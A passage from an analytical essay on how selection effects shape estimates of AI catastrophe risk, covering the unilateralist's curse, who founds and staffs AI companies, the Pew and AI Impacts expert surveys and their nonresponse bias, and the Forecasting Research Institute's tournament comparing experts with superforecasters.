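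The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. *Overconfidence*, a chapter on behavioural economics, describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. By analogy, AI builders might be overconfident about safety if they think it is a routine engineering problem, but not if they think it is very hard. The game supports the fairly narrow claim that people who volunteer for a contest sometimes overlook why their rivals volunteered.

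### When one builder is enough

A market can survive a few overconfident entrants, but with a sufficiently dangerous technology, even one may be too many. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but has to rely on an estimate that contains random error. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who wrongly thinks it is a good idea.

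Let $V^*$ be the true value of the step, $N$ the number of people who could take it, and $F$ the cumulative distribution of their errors, so that $F(x)$ is the chance that an error is below $x$. One person correctly judges a harmful step to be harmful with probability $F(-V^*)$. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1. A single person then has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and about 82% in a group of ten. The harm arises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the most favourable estimate determines whether someone acts.

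Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act than their own judgment suggests. They calculate how much more reluctant for a case where the true values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a group of two, each person should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

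*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, accepts that unilateral action could in principle do harm but disputes that it usually has. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not clearly support their advice. The model also fits AI companies imperfectly, because a founder needs investors, chip suppliers and a large staff to build a frontier system, and any of them might refuse. Their refusals would reduce the curse, unless the people willing to help are also the most optimistic in their own professions.

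The same reasoning applies to estimates of catastrophe. Suppose ten potential founders come from the invented population used earlier for safety researchers, in which the log-odds of catastrophe are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. A typical member of that population puts the probability of catastrophe at about 4.7%. The lowest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the most optimistic founder would have log-odds near −4.5, or a probability of about 1%. Among a hundred potential founders, the most optimistic would be near −5.5, or about 0.4%.

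In the earlier example, the members of this population who put the risk above 10% became safety researchers, and their average estimate was about 16%. A journalist who interviewed a typical safety researcher and the most optimistic founder would hear risk estimates that differed by a factor of about fifteen, even though neither person had learned anything about the risk from their job.

The company's staff would be less extreme than its founder. If everyone in the more optimistic half of the population were equally willing to work there, the staff's average log-odds of catastrophe would be about −3.8, a probability of 2.2%.

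This assumes that the person who sees the least danger is the one who builds. In practice, people also consider the benefits, the money and whether somebody else will build the technology anyway. Let $r$ be the correlation between how keen people are to build and how low they put the risk. If both follow normal curves, the keenest of the ten has expected log-odds of $-3 - 1.54r$. This corresponds to a risk of 1% when $r$ is 1, as above, about 2.3% when $r$ is 0.5, and 4.7% when $r$ is 0, the same as the rest of the group. The correlation could also be negative if worry makes some people want to build. At −0.5, the keenest builder would put the risk at nearly 10%.

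### Who gets hired, and who leaves

Founders choose their colleagues, and most people prefer colleagues who share their basic assumptions. A candidate who said in an interview that the product might end the world would probably not get the job at most companies, though the answer might help at a company whose founders had the same worry. Promotion could have similar effects, since a manager who keeps asking for delays may get fewer chances to lead a launch, even if her judgment is good. AI companies don't publish the risk estimates of the people they hire, reject or promote, so these effects are plausible but untested.

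Departures are easier to observe. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He also said Google had acted responsibly, and at 75 he had other reasons to retire.

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 had more to do with the company itself. Jan Leike had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and a co-founder of OpenAI, left the same week. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed refusing would cost him shares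 worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In August he told *Fortune* that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Some worried employees do leave, and at least one was willing to give up a lot to do so. But losing half of a safety team changes the average opinion at a large company very little. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and its 30 safety specialists put the risk at 30% while everyone else puts it at 5%. The average is 5.75%. If half of the specialists leave, it falls to about 5.4%. Their absence would matter far more in the meetings where a few people decide whether a system is safe to release.

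Many of those who left kept building AI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group including Dario Amodei left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about how to develop AI safely. These moves make the companies more different, but they don't make AI builders as a whole more optimistic. A survey of one company could therefore give a misleading picture of the others.

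### What AI experts told Pew

Surveys of AI experts provide a broader, though imperfect, test. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 American adults, surveyed between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also much more likely to say they were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life (47% against 11%), and that AI would probably benefit them personally (76% against 24%).

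These experts were optimistic about what AI could do for people, but less so about whether anyone would manage it well. 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and about seven in ten were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Both shares were close to the public's. The experts were also nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). They seem more confident than the public that the technology will work, but that doesn't always make them more optimistic about the consequences.

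Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap was much smaller for government, in which 56% and 48% had little or no confidence. People in industry therefore seem to have particular confidence in companies like the ones they work for, rather than being more trusting in general.

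Industry experts may be more trusting because people who trust companies are more willing to work for them, because working there makes people more trusting, or because employees know about precautions that academics can't see. Pew surveyed each person only once, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Any such sorting is also limited, since 39% of the industry experts had little or no confidence that the industry would act responsibly.

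Pew's sample was much broader than the people who build the most capable systems. Pew contacted authors and speakers from 21 conferences, including a leading machine-learning conference, a summit on AI in finance, and meetings on ethics and fairness. An industry respondent might train frontier models or sell fraud-detection software to banks. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list completed the survey. After the first invitations drew few answers, Pew rewrote them to emphasise the topic more, and later added a $25 reward. This may have favoured people with strong feelings about AI, in either direction.

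The high proportion of men in the sample also raised the experts' overall figure. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the respondents were men. If half had been women, with the same opinions within each group, the overall figure would have been about 50%. That is still almost three times the public's 17%, so the sample's gender mix explains only a small part of the gap.

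Pew's list of specific worries covered inaccurate information, impersonation, misuse of personal data, bias, lost jobs, weaker human connection and people not understanding what AI can do, but not extinction or loss of control. On broader questions about AI's pace and effects, Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the industry staff and other experts on their panel. The evidence that people who build AI expect more good from it is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they think catastrophe is less likely.

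### Builders who say the risk is high

Several of the most prominent AI builders have said the risk is substantial. In May 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In March 2024, Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before, put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%. In September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", the top of the range he had given earlier.

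Some builders worried about catastrophic risk from AI before they had much to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that he had no idea how likely human extinction was within a year of human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

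These statements are strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people build AI because they think it is harmless. They make more sense if people build AI when they think it is better than leaving it to others. Musk said in the same 2024 remarks that the likely good outcomes outweighed the bad ones. Anthropic's founders argued that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have developers who cared about safety at the frontier. A person can hold that view and still put the risk at 25% if they think it would be higher without them.

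Believing that AI will become extremely powerful may also raise builders' estimates of the risk. That belief gives people more reason both to work on AI and to fear it, which fits what Gates found in interviews with AI researchers. If AI companies attract people who hold it, they will attract some who are worried as well as some who are hopeful.

Bostrom and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear physics. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He thought the discovery was a threat to mankind and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated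 the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

Rotblat overestimated how likely a rival was to build the bomb first, but he did not underestimate how dangerous it was. His case suggests another way for selection to work. Among people who think a technology is dangerous, those who build it will tend to be the ones who think a rival is most likely to build it first. They could therefore greatly overestimate the competition even if their estimates of catastrophic risk were unbiased.

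Other builders think the danger itself is small. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He and Amodei both led AI research at large companies, but their views on catastrophe differed about as much as those of the concerned and sceptical forecasters described earlier.

### Are the warnings advertising?

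Critics have suggested that AI leaders exaggerate the risk because it helps their businesses. One argument is that customers and investors are drawn to a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Another is that frightened governments may pass rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made the second argument in October 2023, when he accused large technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Ng has AI ventures of his own, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

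Advertising alone would be a strange reason to warn that AI might kill people, since a company can tell investors that its systems are powerful without adding such a warning, as most technology companies do. Warnings may lead to expensive regulation, put off customers and recruits, and give lawyers statements to quote if something goes wrong. Advertising is also a poor explanation for Legg's remarks in 2011, when DeepMind was a young company with no product for the public.

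Still, early warnings about AI could benefit the people who made them. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and concern about AI helped it attract donors and researchers who might not have joined an ordinary technology company. A founder can sincerely believe a warning that also helps raise money. The harm to a company from calling for regulation is also less certain than it looks, since its leader may expect the rules to be mild or to arrive late.

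Leaders' statements about particular laws may be more informative than their statements about extinction, because a law would put specific burdens on them. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Because both statements came from the same person, selection can't explain the change. Possible explanations include commercial interest, a new government, stronger foreign competition, and two years of experience with systems that had not caused a catastrophe.

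The warnings therefore deserve some weight as evidence of what AI leaders believe, especially those made before AI attracted large investments, but less as estimates of the risk. A chief executive who says 25% in an interview has usually not explained how he reached that number, and it can impress both worried regulators and excited investors.

### Optimistic about what?

AI builders are probably more optimistic than average about how useful AI will be. Choice-driven overoptimism predicts this, and Pew's results fit it, although Pew surveyed a broader group of experts than builders, and those experts may have been more optimistic partly because they knew more than the public. The case that builders are also more optimistic about whether people can control very capable systems is much weaker. Some leading builders dismiss the danger, while others rate it higher than most panels of outside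 experts do.

Excessive optimism is most likely in builders' views of their own organisations. In Van den Steen's model, people who pick the action they most believe in also tend to expect to do better than others and to overestimate their control over the result. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) found a similar pattern in a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs. Of these, 81% thought their own business had at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% thought the same of any business like theirs.

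Nobody appears to have asked AI builders the equivalent pair of questions: how likely is your own company to cause a catastrophe, and how likely is a company like yours? The answers would show whether a builder who gives a low estimate trusts the technology or only their colleagues. OpenAI's history gives some reason to expect the two answers to differ. Musk, Amodei and Sutskever all left it and later started AI companies, and each presented his own as a safer way to build the technology, though at most one of the four companies can be the safest.

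## Who answers surveys sent to AI researchers

Most AI researchers neither work on safety nor run companies, so a survey that all of them answered would avoid many of the filters described so far. The best-known attempt is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In January 2024, news outlets covering the survey ran headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

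Those headlines were about the 2023 edition. In October 2025, Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Kestin and Soares still used the 2023 figures when they compared their Harvard audience with AI researchers in March 2026, and the account below uses them too.

### From author list to finished questionnaire

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues set out to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. This left out people at AI companies who don't publish. It also left out the main conferences on AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 2022 edition of the survey had covered only two of the six venues, and adding the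 other four made little difference to the answers. But none of those four specialises in ethics, so the comparison doesn't address Mitchell's objection.

| Stage in 2023 | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Published at one of the six venues | about 21,800 | |
| Had an email address the team could find | 20,066 | 92% |
| Had an address that worked | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 | 18% |
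| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered the survey, a response rate of 15%. Nearly all the others (15,189) never opened the questionnaire, while only 620 opened it and left before the end. If people's opinions strongly affected who took part, they probably did so by affecting who opened the questionnaire.

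Grace's team tried to keep researchers' views on AI risk from affecting who responded. They described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also paid respondents $50, or gave the same amount to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot, a paid group had responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one. Payment should reduce bias because people who find talk of extinction silly may still respond for the money.

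The emails named the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out that extinction would come up. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations under different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and MIRI, and got similar response rates with each. AI Impacts concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

The Harvard audience did know the topic in advance. On nearly the same question about extinction, its mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among Grace's respondents. (The two groups also differed in other ways, and more than two years separated the surveys.)

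### What the researchers answered

All respondents considered a future with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

Later, the organisers randomly assigned each of them one of three more direct questions. The median was 5% among the 1,321 people who estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It was also 5% among the 655 who estimated the chance of this happening within 100 years. But it was 10% among the 661 who estimated the chance that it would happen because humans could not control AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an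 outcome, so the wording evidently had some effect.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes had also been 5% in 2016 and 2022.

### Grace's defence

In 2023, 95% of people who answered any of the survey's questions finished it, so very few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Some critics suspected that unconcerned people had done so. The 2022 survey is weaker evidence against that suspicion because only 73% finished it, though its medians were the same.

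Others suspected that safety researchers had taken part in large numbers. Grace thinks they probably were more likely to answer, and says a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But nearly all safety researchers would presumably say they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% of respondents said this. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if that 58% included everyone in the 10.3%, removing them would lower the share to about 53% and leave the median at 5%.

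Grace's best evidence comes from people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject, meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, compared with 9% for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn others about it.

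The team also looked up public information about 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. The industry gap hardly affects the headline figure, because respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%. The women who responded expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. The shortage of women therefore raises the estimates for both extremes, but only slightly, since women made up about a tenth of the researchers.

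Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person on the list. Of those who did answer, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, so their lower response rate reduces the survey's estimates very slightly, if at all. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, that share was lower, at 48%. If they were also less likely to answer, the survey slightly overstates concern.

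People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average recipient. Those who did respond gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among respondents who had studied in Europe or North America, so the lower response rate among people who had studied in Asia pushes the estimates down.

These differences are small and partly cancel out, but they cover only public information. Two researchers with the same job, country and citation count can disagree completely about extinction risk, and this kind of comparison wouldn't show whether one of them was much more likely to answer.

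### What the critics said

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many reflected the viewpoint of people who expect doom, and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The three direct questions about extinction don't require that assumption, and their median answers were no lower than those for questions that do.

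Still, Dietterich stayed away because of his opinions, and the 492 people who opened the questionnaire and answered nothing may include others like him. In the worst case, all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Counting them would then lower the share who put it at 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. But most of them could see only the first pages of questions before they left, and extinction first came up on the third page.

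Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. The citation figures support her suspicion about junior people, though the senior researchers who answered gave much the same estimates as everyone else. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and regretted it, because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. His answers are in the results, so his complaint is about what the answers mean rather than who gave them.

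Critics also pointed out that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) partly funded the survey. Grace replied that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. A funder's interests could more easily influence which questions a survey includes than who opens the email.

In an online discussion of the paper, another critic argued that a 15% response rate was too low, noting that some leading medical journals want more than 60%. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would get about 10%. Her survey did well by that standard. However, other large surveys may be biased too, so a normal response rate doesn't show that hers is sound.

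The critic suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened the survey, partly because two friends who were computer science professors thought their field was less worried than the results implied. One of the organisers asked why this impression should be less biased than the survey. This was a reasonable reply because two friends are a much smaller and more selected sample than 2,778 respondents. But the critic could still be right that the survey can't settle how worried the field is, even if the critic's own impression of the field is wrong.

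### How much bias would it take?

One defender of the survey asked how large the effect could be. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and researchers with that view are three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share who hold it is about 18%. For example, if 400 of 2,200 researchers hold the view, and 30% of them answer compared with 10% of the other 1,800, the survey collects 120 answers from people who hold the view and 180 from people who don't, so it reports 40%.

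In general, if a share $s$ of respondents hold a view, and holding it makes people $k$ times as likely to answer, the true share is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}.$$

This is the earlier participation formula, rearranged for a view that people either hold or don't. The table applies it to the 40% in the example and to the 58% of Grace's respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

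| How likely people with the view are to answer, compared with others | True share if 40% of respondents hold it | True share if 58% of respondents hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 48% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 18% | 31% |

The defender found it implausible that worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer an invitation that mentioned only progress in AI. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 33% of the worried researchers would have had to answer, compared with 11% of the others. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around 1.5-fold, and the defender guessed that the effect of opinion was no larger and could go in either direction.

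Even that smaller effect would matter for the headline claim that at least half of AI researchers see a risk of 5% or more. That claim is false if researchers who see such a risk are about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. The claim that many researchers see such a risk is much safer, because they would still make up nearly a third of AI researchers even if they were three times as likely to answer.

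The answers from respondents who had thought little about AI risk make it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the 5% median, but those answers can't show whether dismissive researchers chose not to respond. A researcher who had barely considered AI risk and thought it absurd may have deleted the email, and would then be missing from that subgroup as well as from the full sample.

In 2024 the organisers sent tens of thousands of invitations and gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 people used it. Two of them, or one in six, said one of their reasons was to prevent possible effects of such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to present-day problems. If one in six of the people who didn't answer in 2023 had stayed away because they thought the danger was negligible, and the other non-respondents resembled those who answered, the true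 median would have been just below 5%. Twelve replies are far too few to tell whether this happened.

Excitement about AI could also make researchers more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Like AI builders, these researchers could think the risk is either low or high.

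Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the answers change as more of them take part. The difficulty is getting more of them to take part. One of the organisers said an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

### Pursuing the people who did not answer

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups and tried to persuade people to answer it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that 170 of 549 people did. Both the response rates and the answers varied a great deal between groups. The last column gives the mean probability that machines able to do most human jobs would lead to an existential catastrophe.

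| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at two conferences on AGI | 65% | 24% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

The mean across all respondents was 18%, but it would have been about 12% if each group had counted in proportion to its size, because the most worried groups also had the highest response rates. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking. Their invitation also said the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and gave its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". Grace's later invitation was much vaguer.

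Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades and had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in the survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. In their letter, Müller and Bostrom had urged people who thought the exercise futile to answer anyway.

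Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people at random from those who had not answered, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Of the three who replied, the two highly cited authors expected human-level machines sooner than was typical of their group, and the conference participant's date fell between the conference group's median and mean. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no sign that non-respondents expected such machines later. However, they compared only dates, not estimates of harm, and 25 of the 28 had still not answered, probably including anyone who agreed with Dreyfus.

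### A larger survey that asked about worries

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers about their hopes and concerns. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reported the first results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the concerns in detail. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it in other fields. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment.

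Of the people emailed, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on everyone who started. Grace puts it at 4%, based only on the responses analysed. A fairer way to compare this survey with Grace's is by the share of people emailed who finished, which was about 5% for this survey and 13% for hers.

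The UCL sample is about 50% larger than Grace's, but Grace notes that the UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, reports no attempt to measure nonresponse bias. The team accepts that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. They criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers for the probability of extinction, which they think treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

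Their own survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came up in 11%, other misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and the effect on jobs in 7%. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't, which fits what Gates found in interviews.

Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Some related answers were also counted under other categories, including alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%).

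The two surveys largely agree on the ranking of worries. When Grace and colleagues asked people to rate 11 scenarios, the spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for a probability of extinction, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 5% median.

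## How the choice of panel changes the estimate

Grace and colleagues started with a list of published authors and invited all of them. Most other studies of AI catastrophe use a panel, a smaller group whose members the organisers choose or accept individually and then question at length. Panel members usually think for longer, write down their reasons and see what others wrote. But the organisers must decide who counts as an expert. Ezra Karger, an economist, has run several such studies as a research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he called "expert" "a very amorphous concept" and said he had no good definition of it.

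### How organisers fill a panel

One way to choose a panel is to ask trusted people for names. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the half of its adversarial collaboration that was concerned about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community referred the 11 specialists in that group. This was reasonable because the institute was looking for people who were worried. The same method would bias a panel meant to represent a whole field, since people tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect, who often think as they do.

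Suppose that 30% of a field is worried about catastrophe, but 12 of a panel's first 20 members are. Each of the 20 recommends one more person. Worried members name a worried colleague 65% of the time, and the others do so 15% of the time. If the first 20 had matched the field, these rates would have kept the worried share at 30%. Instead, about 9 of the 20 new members will be worried, which makes 21 out of 40. A majority of the panel is still worried, although 70% of the field is not. If the new members then recommended 20 more people, about 38% of those would be worried, so the excess of worried members shrinks slowly.

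An open call lets people put themselves forward, but the organisers still decide where to advertise and whom to accept. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, recruited through a public form, invitations, recommendations and the organisers' own contacts. Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a policy institute, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A professor who had spent twenty years on computer vision and never written about risk would probably not have qualified. The rule makes sense for a study of AI risks, but it favours people who already thought those risks were worth studying.

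Organisers can also set targets by field. In the institute's 2022 tournament, Karger's team roughly matched the number of experts on each topic to the number of questions about it, so there were more AI experts than climate experts. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They also looked for prestige within each field. Thirty of the 41 professors in the computer science group worked at top-20 institutions, and 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies.

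The exact proportions may matter less than whether a group is included at all. If policy researchers gave a mean estimate of 10% and the other three groups gave 4%, this panel's mean would be 6.1%, and a panel with equal numbers from each group would have a mean of 5.5%. Leaving out policy researchers would lower the mean to 4%.

### Two pools, the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the clearest test of how much the choice of panel matters, because two groups answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The institute recruited experts by contacting academic labs, companies and think tanks, asking acquaintances to pass the invitation on, and advertising on an effective altruism forum. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them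 were experts on one of the topics.

Forecasters first gave their estimates privately. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' conclusions. The institute gave prizes for explanations that teammates found useful, and set money aside to reward accurate forecasts about events up to 2030. Because a prize paid in 2100 would not motivate people today, forecasters also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say about the long-run risks, and were rewarded for coming close. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people without an incentive. However, the institute's main figures for 2100 are forecasters' own beliefs, which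 carried no reward.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural events, such as asteroid impacts, cause human extinction | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
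| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The figures for AI and nuclear weapons in the first column come from specialists in those subjects. The AI specialists' estimates were about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for catastrophe.

Karger had wondered whether experts would give higher numbers for everything, perhaps because they were less used to small probabilities. The two groups' agreement about natural events counts against this. But scientists have estimated how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so the groups may have agreed because they relied on the same research.

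The groups also agreed more about AI's progress than about its dangers. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They differed far more on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters 2–3%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what very capable AI would do to the world, a subject in which neither group has special training.

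Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in months of argument. In their first, private answers, the experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The experts' figure had halved by the end, but it was still about eight times the superforecasters'. More experts than superforecasters dropped out along the way, which makes the change harder to interpret.

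They also found that people who rated AI risk as high overestimated how high others would rate it. They suggest that forecasters looked for evidence that confirmed their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. A selection effect could also produce this mistake, because someone who mostly talks to worried colleagues will think worry is more common than it is.

### Who took part in the tournament

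About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference could explain much of the gap or very little of it. Suppose the AI experts attended at the same rate as the other experts. Their median of 3% means that at least half answered 3% or more. Even if all of the 42% who had been to a meetup answered 3% or more, another 8% of the group must have too, which is about one in seven of those who had never been. The other six in seven could have answered like the superforecasters or like their colleagues without changing the median.

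Attendance is also a rough measure of opinion, since a biologist may go once because a friend is giving a talk.

Karger pointed out that selection could have worked in the other direction too. The most worried experts may have thought they had better things to do than spend 50 hours on forecasts. Three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. If many others stayed away for that reason, a typical superforecaster would give a figure even lower than 0.38%. Karger described the experts as a convenience sample and said he would have liked to sample from a defined list of about 2,000 people.

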